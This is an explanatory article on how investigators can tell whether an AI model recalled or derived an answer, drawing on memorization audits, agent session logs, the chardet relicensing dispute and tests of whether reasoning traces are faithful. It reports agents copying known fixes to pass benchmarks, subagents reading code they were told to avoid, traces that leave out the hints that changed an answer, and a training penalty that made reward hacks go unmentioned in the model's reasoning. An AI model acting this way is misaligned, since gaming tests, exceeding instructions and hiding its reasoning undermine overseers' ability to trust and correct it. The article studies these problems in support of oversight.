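They measured how good the moves were and how often the models broke the rules, which are the same in every position. With little or no extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the common openings, 8.2% of the positions reached by random moves and 51.6% of the scattered positions. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Models that had learned to apply the rules reliably shouldn't have proposed so many illegal moves in unfamiliar positions.

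However, the player to move is also in check in 54% of the scattered positions, compared with 0.4% of the common openings, and a player in check has to deal with the threat to the king immediately. Depending on the model, positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on scattered boards. When the researchers left out every position with a check, illegal moves were still more common on scattered boards than in the positions reached by random moves, but the difference was smaller. Claude also failed in some cases because it wrote out its reasoning, against instructions, and reached the output limit. Without those answers, its rate of illegal moves on scattered boards was 54.3%.

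On the scattered boards, GPT-5 proposed illegal moves 65% of the time with minimal reasoning and 12.4% of the time with moderate reasoning. The researchers measured both rates by reading its moves in a notation that gives the start and target squares. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorized, because each extra token improved play proportionally less in unfamiliar positions. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the largest proportional improvement in play, 85.3%, came in the positions reached by random moves, since none of those positions were in the database.

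### Reworded programming tasks

Some tests change the wording of a problem but not its answer. Djiré and colleagues tested eight code-writing models on 19 benchmarks, rewording instructions or renaming variables. They changed each task at five increasing levels and recorded the biggest drop in performance between consecutive levels. A model that has memorized a task in its original wording should be more sensitive to such changes than one that can solve it.

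StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on the APPS benchmark, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most of the code-writing benchmarks. StarCoder's training data includes APPS, which supports the idea that it had memorized the tasks. But the data also includes the CodeContest benchmark, where StarCoder's sensitivity did not stand out. The test may have missed this training, or StarCoder may have memorized little of CodeContest.

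High sensitivity can also mean that the model doesn't know enough to solve the reworded task. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too. The models showed low sensitivity to changes in CVEFixes and Defects4J, two benchmarks of software faults that researchers have long suspected of leaking into training data. Djiré and colleagues think the models may have learned general patterns from these benchmarks. They also suggest that a model that has seen many copies of a task may recall the answer even when the wording changes a little.

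Small tests of this kind can be very noisy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* compared models' accuracy on original and paraphrased versions of 100 exam questions. On the paraphrases, Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points, but GPT-4o's rose by 8.9. GPT-4o had written the paraphrases, which may have made them easier for it.

A model's failure on an altered problem is better evidence of recall if its wrong answer would have been right for the original. But the altered problem may also be harder or ambiguous, or the model may have made an ordinary slip. Auditors can help rule out these explanations by testing the same changes on people or models that haven't seen the original, and by including new problems of similar difficulty.

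*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) provides more direct evidence that memorization can raise scores without improving general ability. Zhang and Emami trained sets of models that differed only in how strongly the training rewarded confident predictions of the training text. For each of five benchmarks, they put 50 questions into the training data and kept 950 out. As the reward grew stronger, accuracy on the 50 included questions rose for every model and benchmark, by up to about 38 percentage points between the weakest and strongest settings, while accuracy on the other questions barely changed.

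### Separating memorization from reasoning in the weights

Someone with access to a model's weights can try to remove memorized content and see which abilities remain. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method uses curvature, which describes how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights change in a particular direction.

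Changing the weights that store one memorized passage can greatly increase the error on that passage but hardly changes the error on most other text. Changing weights that many texts rely on increases the error on all of them. So when the error is averaged over a large sample of text, its curvature is high along the weight directions that serve general abilities and low along those that store individual passages.

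The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model and split its weight matrices into components. They estimated each component's curvature as a product:

curvature = strength of the input signal × sensitivity of the error to the output

A component scores highly if a lot of activity passes through it and the model's error depends heavily on its output. The researchers then removed the low-scoring components from three of the model's layers.

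The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model could recite exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. After the edit, its performance was 95% to 106% of the original on tests of logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions that came with a text containing the answer, and 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory. This is good evidence that reciting text and logical reasoning depend on partly different weights.

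After the edit, performance on mathematics fell to between 66% and 74% of its original level. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, ending with 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized such sums or calculated them with specialized weights that the edit removed. The second explanation would fit the large collections of narrow arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models.

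Checking whether the edited model can still produce an answer is an unreliable test of whether the original model recalled it. In the sheep problem, the edited model still set out the right steps but no longer reached the correct total, and that failure doesn't show that the original model had recalled the total. The edit also left some memorized passages intact and made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. It separates kinds of ability on average, over many examples, so it can't classify a single answer.

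### From the audit to a particular answer

A model that has memorized an answer may still have derived it on the occasion in dispute, just as someone who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 can still multiply it out. An extraction test prompts the model to recite, whereas the user may have asked it to solve a problem, and the two requests can lead to different computations. An audit that finds the answer in memory makes recall more likely, but deciding between recall and derivation requires evidence about how the model produced that particular answer.

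Passing an audit is weaker evidence of derivation than failing one is of recall. Suppose an extraction test flags 30% of recalled answers and 2% of derived ones, and recall and derivation seemed equally likely beforehand. If the test flags an answer, the probability of recall rises from 50% to about 94%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 42%, because the test misses most recalled answers.

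Several audits can all miss the same thing, so passing them all is weaker evidence than it might seem. Extraction tests miss an idea that a model has stored without its wording. An altered-problem test may miss it too, because a model can adapt a published proof to a new problem, as three systems did with a proof by Richard Schwartz. An audit of the weights also can't detect an answer the model found by searching the web while it worked.

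## Read the record of the work: drafts, session logs and tool calls

To find out how a model reached an answer, an investigator needs a record of its work. Models increasingly work as agents, running commands, opening files and searching the web over many steps, and the software that operates them usually logs each step. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a log as a question followed by rounds of reasoning, action and observation. In each round, the model writes some reasoning and takes an action, such as a web search, and the result enters its context window, where the model can use it in the next round.

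A session can leave other records too, and each has its own blind spot.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and settings | What the user asked for, supplied and prohibited | Whether the model complied |
| Tool calls and results | Which files and pages the model opened, in what order, and the text it received | Anything the model already knew |
| Saved versions | When each part of the work existed and how it changed | Where the changes came from |
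| Discarded attempts | Ideas that failed, and sometimes another source | Attempts that nobody saved |
| Reasoning trace | The steps the model wrote down | Steps it left out |

Tool results are usually the most reliable of these records because the model doesn't write them. A reasoning trace is the model's own text, so it may not accurately show how the model reached its answer.

### Lookups and recall

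*Glasseek* (2026), which describes how to train and evaluate search agents, prints part of a log in which an agent opens a file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agent's stated goal is to find the question and its reference answer, and the file gives the answer as "Leeds". This proves that the agent looked up the answer. A visit to Hugging Face alone would prove much less, since the site also hosts plenty of legitimate material. In another case, the agent found the answer in a published log of a different agent's attempt at the same question, so publishing process records can spoil a test for later models.

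Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of exposure. A search may return links to a benchmark, a page may contain the wording of the question, or a page may contain both the question and its answer. They examined the logs of an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical benchmarks, using another model to judge whether a page revealed the answer. Measured against human labels on one benchmark, this judge found 83.3% of the real cases and produced no false positives.

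A log can prove that a model received an answer, but that alone doesn't show that the model used it. On the benchmark MedMCQA, the agent answered 97.5% of questions correctly when a page had revealed the answer, compared with 84.4% when it had only received suspicious links. The lookup may not explain the whole difference, because questions with answers online may also be easier. On the harder MedXpertQA, the agent got only 72.7% right even when a page had revealed the answer.

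A model doesn't open a file to recall something, so recall leaves no lookup in the log. The same weights help compute every token, whether the model is reciting a proof or working one out, and the log contains only the resulting text. If a log shows no lookups, the answer came from the weights, the prompt or both, and the model may have either recalled or derived it.

An agent's log can also show many searches even if the agent recalled the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports tests of agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that should require long web searches. Without search tools, one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The experimenters then gave the agents a search engine but removed every document that supported the right answer. MiniMax scored 8.0%, far below its score without search tools.

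*LiveBrowseComp* proposes that agents often guess from memory, search for confirmation, and abandon a correct guess when they can't confirm it. The logs support this. For every model, the key information in more than half of the search queries had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. An investigator can make the same check by finding where the answer first appears in a log. If the model searched for the answer by name before any page had mentioned it, no retrieved page was its original source. But the model could have remembered the name or inferred it from clues in the question, and the log can't show which.

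### Agents that looked up the fix

A session log can show that a model looked up an answer that was already online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. The study used SWE-bench Pro, whose problems, like those of SWE-bench Verified, already have public fixes. An auditing model read 731 logs from Claude Opus 4.8, run at its highest reasoning setting. The auditor saw each problem and the full log, but not whether the solution had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful solutions, Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving one.

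In 57% of the logs, the agent had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had searched the project's version history, which still contained the later change that fixed the problem. In a task from a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a fault using the copy of the program installed on its computer, but the fault didn't occur because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

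Cursor then removed the old history and blocked most internet access. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

The score fell much less than the audit might suggest. If 63% of Opus's successes were retrieved, those successes made up about 55% of all the tasks, yet blocking the sources lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus could apparently still solve about three quarters of the tasks for which it had looked up the fix. So a lookup shows how the model got this answer, but not that the model couldn't have derived it. The lower score can also still include recalled answers, since blocking the web doesn't remove any fixes that the model remembers from training.

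The 63% figure also depends on the auditing model, and Jain gives no error rate for that model. In 2025, CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, used a similar tool on its own logs and had people check each success the tool flagged as cheating. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found only two that OpenAI's o3 had solved by reading a newer version of the code, and none for four other models. CAISI warned that its tool could have missed cases. Newer models probably cheat this way more often, but the two studies used different tasks and tools, so they don't show how much more often.

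### Chardet and the clean room

In the Cursor study, the logs showed agents copying a known fix. The rewrite of chardet in early 2026 is a harder case, because the model had probably learned the old code in training and the dispute is about a whole program.

Chardet is a Python library that guesses a file's character encoding, the system that represents its text as bytes. Programmers download it more than 130 million times a month. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla, and released it under the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence that anyone who distributes a modified version must keep. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, wanted it to become part of Python's standard library, but the LGPL prevented this. He rewrote it with Claude in five days, and on 2 March 2026 he released the result as version 7.0.0 under the much more permissive MIT licence.

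Programmers who want to replace a program without copying it can use a clean room. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team writes a new program from that specification without seeing the original code. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) gives the example of Compaq, which cloned the IBM PC's basic software this way in 1982. Because the second team has no access to the original code, any resemblance must come from the specification, the nature of the task or chance.

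Blanchard calls his process an approximation of a clean room. He wrote the requirements, and Claude wrote the code in an empty Git repository. But he had worked on the old code for more than a decade, and he accepts that Claude had trained on it. After people questioned whether the new version was independent, he published the transcripts of his sessions with Claude and a list of every time it had read the old code.

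### What Claude read during the rewrite

Blanchard told Claude not to use any code under the LGPL or GPL and not to look at the existing chardet code. He also set Claude Code, the program that runs Claude as a programming agent, to ask permission for any command that didn't use Git. On the first day, 25 February, a subagent (a helper that Claude starts for part of a task) tried to list all the files in his copy of the old project. He refused permission and interrupted it. It then tried to list the folder above that one, and he refused again. The attempts stopped after he moved the new project to a different part of his computer.

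These entries show that the instruction alone wasn't enough. They also make the record more believable, since someone tidying it up would have had reason to omit them. Claude did read some of the old code later.

| Date | Old files read | Who decided to read them | What Claude took from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py`, `languages.py` | Blanchard | Character substitutions and the languages that use each encoding |
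| 26 February | `__init__.py` from two versions | Claude, for a speed comparison Blanchard had requested | Names and default values of function parameters |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py`, `__init__.py` | Subagents | Constants, a table of encoding names and the behaviour of old options |

The summary at the top of Blanchard's post gives the impression that subagents read old code in three sessions despite his instructions, but his detailed list has reads in five sessions. He had asked for the reads in three of those, and subagents clearly sought out old code on their own initiative only on 27 February. The discrepancy doesn't look like an attempt to hide anything, since the details are in the same post, but it's a good reason to read the log and not just the summary.

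The largest exposure was on 27 February, when all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` entered Claude's context window. That file contains parts of the old design that go back to Mozilla, including the system that chooses between detectors. Blanchard admits that this was the kind of exposure he had tried to avoid. But he had committed the new detection engine two days earlier, and Claude was now working on an outer layer that lets programs written for the old version use the new one.

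If the dates are right, Claude can't have copied the engine as it stood on 25 February from a file it first opened on 27 February. The dates don't rule out copying in later changes to the engine, but an investigator could check those changes by comparing the early commits with the version that Blanchard released.

According to Blanchard, Claude never opened the old files that do the main detection, except to search some language files for encoding names. A log can support a claim like this well if it covers every session.

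### What Claude already knew

To find out what Claude remembered, Blanchard asked it to describe chardet's design in as much detail as possible without searching the web or running commands. Claude described how the old program tests each byte against a table of permitted sequences and uses letter frequencies to choose between the remaining encodings. It even worked through an example in which two bytes are invalid in one encoding but form the Chinese character 你 in another.

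The description also contained errors. Claude got the relationships between the detectors wrong, left out three of them and gave the wrong formula for confidence in the UTF-8 encoding. It invented the names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE for states that appear in the code only as numbers.

The invented names are evidence that Claude was reconstructing the design from general memory rather than reciting the file. But that kind of memory would also let a model reuse an idea without copying any text. The test was also a poor measure of verbatim recall, because Blanchard asked for a description. An extraction test on the old files would have better checked whether Claude could reproduce the code.

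### Similarity scores

Blanchard's main evidence against copying came from JPlag, a program that universities use to detect plagiarism in student code. JPlag ignores names and layout, converts each program into a sequence of tokens that represent its structure, and measures how much of the code consists of runs of tokens that both programs share. Versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 had an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30%. Most earlier pairs of consecutive versions had averages between 81% and 99%.

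The average is less impressive than it looks. JPlag calculates it from the combined length of both programs, and version 6 has about 293,000 lines, mostly generated data, while version 7 has about 4,000. The maximum measures the match as a share of the shorter program. The ratio of the two scores implies that even if every line of version 7 had come from version 6, the average would have been only about 3%:

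0.04 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.03

Blanchard agrees that version 6 derived from version 5, but the average similarity between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 was only 3.30% because he had added so much new material. The maximum similarity was 80.05%. The maximum of 1.30% is therefore better evidence than the average. It comes from three short matches, which consist of import statements, code for reading command-line options, and a list of language codes that happens to have the same structure as some unrelated lines.

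A second program, Copydetect, matched about 10% of the old `universaldetector.py` to the new detector file, including a table that pairs encodings such as EUC-KR and CP949. The table was probably looked up, because Blanchard's log records subagents taking a table of encoding names from the old file on 27 February. Blanchard argues that anyone could arrive at such a table independently from published standards. A lookup may not matter legally, since the table is largely factual and Blanchard wrote most of the old file. Still, the case shows how a reader can use a log to identify the source of a match that a similarity score can only detect.

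An agent can also get a low similarity score with the original code open. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026), a study prompted by the chardet dispute, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues had agents rewrite six copyleft Python projects with the originals available. Of the 54 rewrites where they requested a completely new design, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag, including six below 5%.

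Chardet's score would be below 5% on their measure too. Suppose an agent without access to the original always scored that low. Since 6 of 54 agents with access also did, a score below 5% would be about nine times as likely without access as with it. That is useful evidence of independence, but someone who already strongly suspected copying could still have reason to suspect it.

Moumoula and colleagues also found that the score depends heavily on luck. Differences between repeated runs with the same project, agent and prompt accounted for 61% of the variation, while the choice of agent accounted for less than 1%. If each rewrite has a 6 in 54 chance of scoring below 5%, someone who tries ten has about a 69% chance of getting at least one such score. A published score is therefore much more informative if the record shows how many rewrites the person tried.

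Better software for comparing programs may not solve the problem. In *Launder-Bench*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write specifications of existing projects, then write new programs from those specifications without access to the original code. For each rewrite, they gave detection programs 20 candidate sources, including the true one. The best method that could handle every project ranked the true source first 22% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. That figure fell to 1% when the source also had to score higher than independent programs of the same kind had reached.

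Hu and colleagues call these rewrites "laundered" and count them all as derived from the originals, although the procedure is close to clean-room development. Copyright usually doesn't protect the ideas in a specification, but those ideas matter to someone who wants to know whether a model came up with the design.

### The argument over the licence

Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. He argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because its makers had "ample exposure" to the old code, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code, and that he could show the new code was independent by measuring it.

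Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, raised a good objection to relying on similarity scores. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a comparison would find little similarity, but most people would still say that the new code derived from the old. A low score alone therefore can't settle whether code is derived. However, a translation would keep the old program's structure, and version 7 apparently doesn't. The old code runs many detectors in parallel and compares their confidence, while the new code eliminates encodings in a sequence of twelve stages.

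Willison leaned towards accepting the rewrite as legitimate but found the arguments on both sides credible. In *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, Ronacher (2026) argued that throwing away all the code and starting again produces a new ship, even if it keeps the old name. He admitted he was very biased because he had wanted chardet under a different licence for years. He also wrote that Blanchard had given Claude only the old version's interface and tests, but the transcripts show that Claude also read several other files.

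Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current version of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring chardet 7 to use that licence. In a comment quoted by Willison, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected material from the old versions in the new one. In *The Chardet Controversy*, a lawyer's commentary on the case, Meeker says this analysis is probably right under copyright law.

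Fontana raised a different concern on a Fedora project mailing list, in a thread that Beasley (2026) started. He questioned putting a licence like MIT on code written by AI at all if copyright doesn't protect that code. Blanchard responded by switching to 0BSD, which imposes almost no conditions. Bradley Kuhn, who posts as bkuhn, said he was leading an analysis of the case for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects. He expected it to take a long time and advised commercial users of chardet to call their lawyers in the meantime.

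The record supports Fontana's point about copyright. The transcripts and similarity scores are strong evidence that little of the old text survives in version 7 and that Claude saw only a few of the old files while it worked. But they don't show how much of the new design Claude worked out and how much it remembered.

Blanchard argues that the design resembles detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM more than the old chardet, because everyone who tackles this problem arrives at similar techniques. That makes the shared techniques weak evidence of copying from chardet. But the other detectors are public too, so Claude may have learned the techniques from them. Another test would be to look for files on which versions 6 and 7 make the same unusual error and the other detectors don't.

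### Checking a record

Chardet has an unusually detailed public record. Another developer used Claude to make open-source versions of seven Adobe programs, which he released in October 2026 and described as clean-room work. Guadamuz (2026) points out in *Recreating Adobe* that it was still unclear how much of the code Claude had written and how much the developer had guided it. Without a log, readers have only the developer's description of the work as clean-room.

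An investigator who has a log should first find out what produced it. In *Working With Claude Code Transcripts*, Massey (2025) describes asking Claude to keep transcripts of its own sessions. Claude sometimes failed to do so, and sometimes wrote summaries and called them transcripts. Claude Code also saves each session automatically, and tools such as the one Willison describes in *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* can turn those files into web pages. Even automatic logs can have gaps. wal.sh's *REPL-Driven Schema Archaeology* mentions an update that fixed a bug that kept Claude Code from saving transcripts of sessions started from a popular code editor.

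A good way to look for gaps in the record is to compare logs from different programs. Every commit in a project should correspond to a session in which someone wrote that code, so a large commit with no matching session suggests that a transcript is missing. This check can't detect a conversation in a separate chat window or something a person read on their phone. For example, Blanchard wrote his first list of requirements on his phone, and no Claude Code transcript could show what he was looking at while he wrote it.

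Git's records can also mislead readers about authorship and dates. Git records who committed a line, not who composed it, so all 3,931 lines of the new chardet carry Blanchard's name, although he has said that he didn't write the code by hand. The date on a commit comes from the user's own computer, and the user can change it. It's harder to alter the history later without anyone noticing, because Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and the previous commit's identifier. Changing an old commit therefore changes every identifier after it. If someone else copied the project on a known date, everything in that copy must have existed by then.

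Ordinary updates can also change a record. The release note that Willison copied in March 2026 called version 7.0.0 "MIT-licensed". Chardet's online documentation now calls the same version "0BSD-licensed", even though Blanchard changed the licence after the release. Someone with only the current page would get the history of the dispute wrong.

The person who publishes a record often has an interest in the outcome. Blanchard states that he removed nothing from his transcripts, but they come from his own computer, and outsiders have no second copy to compare them with. In his first reply to Pilgrim, he wrote that he had started "with no access to the old source tree". But Willison read the plan that Claude had left in the project and noticed that it referred to one of the old files. Blanchard had published the plan without selecting it as evidence, and such working documents are often more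 useful than a list prepared for a dispute.

Investigators also have to find out which records someone deleted and why. John McDaid's missing voice notes did little harm to Ed Sheeran's case because McDaid routinely deleted recordings he didn't need. It would be more suspicious if a company that normally keeps all its logs couldn't produce the ones from the period in dispute.

Very large records are also hard to review. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts, but these didn't capture all the relevant activity, and OpenAI had removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. In a case like this, an investigator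 should read the important entries in full and test the AI readers on transcripts that people have already checked.

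## Check whether the written reasoning produced the answer

If a log shows that a model looked nothing up, an investigator has to rely largely on its reasoning trace. The model produces the trace while it works, but the trace may omit what actually led the model to the answer. The omission doesn't have to be deceptive, just as a songwriter who subconsciously copies a tune isn't lying about where it came from.

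Unlike a recording or a witness's account, a trace can also help produce the answer. The model reads what it has written so far, so an early step can affect a later one, as a carried 1 affects the next column of a sum. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the view that a trace is a store for the model's computation rather than a message to a reader. Researchers can therefore change the trace and check whether the answer changes.

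*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer passes through the trace. In a shortcut, the model gets the answer directly from the prompt, and the trace has little effect on it, even if it reads like a complete argument. Recall can be a shortcut if a familiar question is enough for the model to retrieve a stored answer.

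### Planted hints

Researchers usually can't tell when a model has recalled an answer, so they supply a source for the answer themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, note the model's answer, and ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

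Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this experiment in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed trace is not evidence that it is complete.

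Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models, some from early 2026, and 498 questions. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the hint used.

| What the hint contained | Answers changed | Traces that acknowledged it |
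|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The hint most like a memory, a claim that the model had given this answer before, had the lowest disclosure rate. But only about 11% of answers changed when this hint was added, and a model sometimes switches answers by chance when its prompt changes. So in some of the cases where the model didn't mention the hint, the hint may not have affected the answer.

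The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's main judge, a Claude model, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method began with a keyword search, which accepts even a passing mention of the professor whose opinion is given as a hint. For that hint, the first method gave a rate of 53.9% and the second 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests this is because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. An investigator shouldn't apply a rate from one experiment to a dispute over a different model and task.

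*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider a question and find an argument that determines its new answer. The trace would accurately report the argument but leave out why the model looked for it.

Investigators should ask for the trace as well as the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

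Most of these experiments use hints that point to wrong answers, whereas a memorized proof helps the model. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models treat useful memories the same way, a trace that doesn't mention recall is very weak evidence of derivation. Suppose that recall and derivation seem equally likely at first, and that a model which derives an answer never mentions remembering it. The effect of a silent trace then depends on how often the model admits recall:

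| How often the model admits recall | Probability of recall after a silent trace |
|---|---|
| 70% | 23% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 2% | 49% |

An admission, such as GPT-5.2's remark about Django versions in OpenAI's audit, is much more informative than silence.

Traces can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model might answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasoning for each. The answers can't both be right, so at least one must have come from something other than sound reasoning, perhaps a preference for saying yes.

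### A penalty on the reasoning trace

Training can make a trace less informative. Chen and colleagues trained models by rewarding results, and when the models learned to exploit hints to earn more reward, they mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time. In October 2026, Google reported a case in which training acted directly on the trace.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language about hacking became 61% less frequent, while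 features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% drop measures words, so it doesn't show that the model had mostly stopped taking shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell much less, from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the solutions suggest, the number the model didn't discuss openly roughly quadrupled.

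In a comparable run done after Google hid the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the trace caused the decline, although the affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

The penalty made the trace a worse record of how the model reached its answers. Suppose an investigator thinks a shortcut and an honest solution are equally likely, and that honest solutions never mention shortcuts. At the start of training, a trace that didn't mention a shortcut would have lowered the probability that the model used one from 50% to about 10%. By the end, the same evidence would have lowered it only to about 27%. Someone reading a single trace could not detect this difference, so the investigator needs to know whether any reward or penalty in training depended on the model's written reasoning.

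The same thing could happen with recall. If a developer penalized a model for writing that it recognized a problem, the model might learn to stop writing this without relying on its memory any less. Its traces would then look more like derivations and would mislead an investigator who trusted them.

### Cut the trace short or add a mistake

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed tests that don't depend on what a model admits. To find out whether the model had settled on its answer before it finished writing, they used the following steps:

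1. Have the model write a trace and answer the question.
2. Cut the trace back to nothing, then to its first sentence, then to its first two, and so on.
3. At each point, make the model answer immediately.
4. Count how often the answer matches the one that followed the full trace.

If the answer is the same after one sentence as after six, the other five probably didn't determine it.

In a second test, the researchers replaced one sentence in the trace with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue. One problem said that 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one television, and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures and chosen 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was still among the options. The answer therefore depended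 on the written step.

Lanham and colleagues applied both tests to a model with 175 billion weights. They scored each benchmark on each test, where 0 means that changing the trace never altered the answer.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Score for cutting the trace | Score for adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
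| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On ARC Easy, the model almost always gave the same answer whatever the researchers did to the trace. On AQuA, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On LogiQA, the trace influenced the answers without making them much more accurate.

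Lanham and colleagues also checked whether a trace helps just by giving the model more time to compute. They replaced it with a row of dots, and accuracy was no better than with no trace. When another model paraphrased the trace, performance stayed about the same, so the useful information probably wasn't hidden in the exact wording. These results come from a 2023 model that usually wrote three to six sentences, and current reasoning models write far more.

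Larger models in the study wrote less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, likely in part because they could solve more of the problems without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites later work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A trace is therefore better evidence that the model derived its answer when the problem takes a long calculation than when the question is easy.

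A model may also correct a planted mistake later in the trace, which makes the trace look less important than it was. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by corrupting a step and removing everything after it. It also compares the model's internal states with and without the corruption, which can reveal an effect even if the answer stays the same.

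Both tests can detect reasoning that a model adds after settling on an answer, but they can't detect a recalled argument. Suppose a model has memorized a proof and writes it out line by line. Each line helps it produce the next, so cutting or corrupting the proof may well change the conclusion. The written proof did produce the answer, even though the model recalled the proof instead of deriving it.

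### Resample from a midpoint

A model may reach the same answer by different routes on different runs, so a single trace shows only one possible route. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of a sentence in a trace by keeping everything before it and having the model rewrite the rest, often 100 times. They compare the answers when the sentence is present with the answers when the model writes something different in its place. If the answers hardly change, the sentence probably had little effect.

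Having the model write the replacement sentences avoids a problem with handwritten edits, which may not fit the surrounding reasoning. In one simulated dilemma, handwritten sentences had no effect on the model's immediate plans 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for replacements the model wrote itself. A test that relies on handwritten mistakes may therefore underestimate how much the written reasoning affects the answer.

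An idea can return after the researchers remove it, so Macar and colleagues also count how many times they have to intervene before it stops returning. An investigator could do the same with the key step of a proof. If the model returned to an unusual step every time, it probably didn't reach that step by a lucky guess. But it might have remembered the step or found it by a reliable method, and resampling wouldn't show which.

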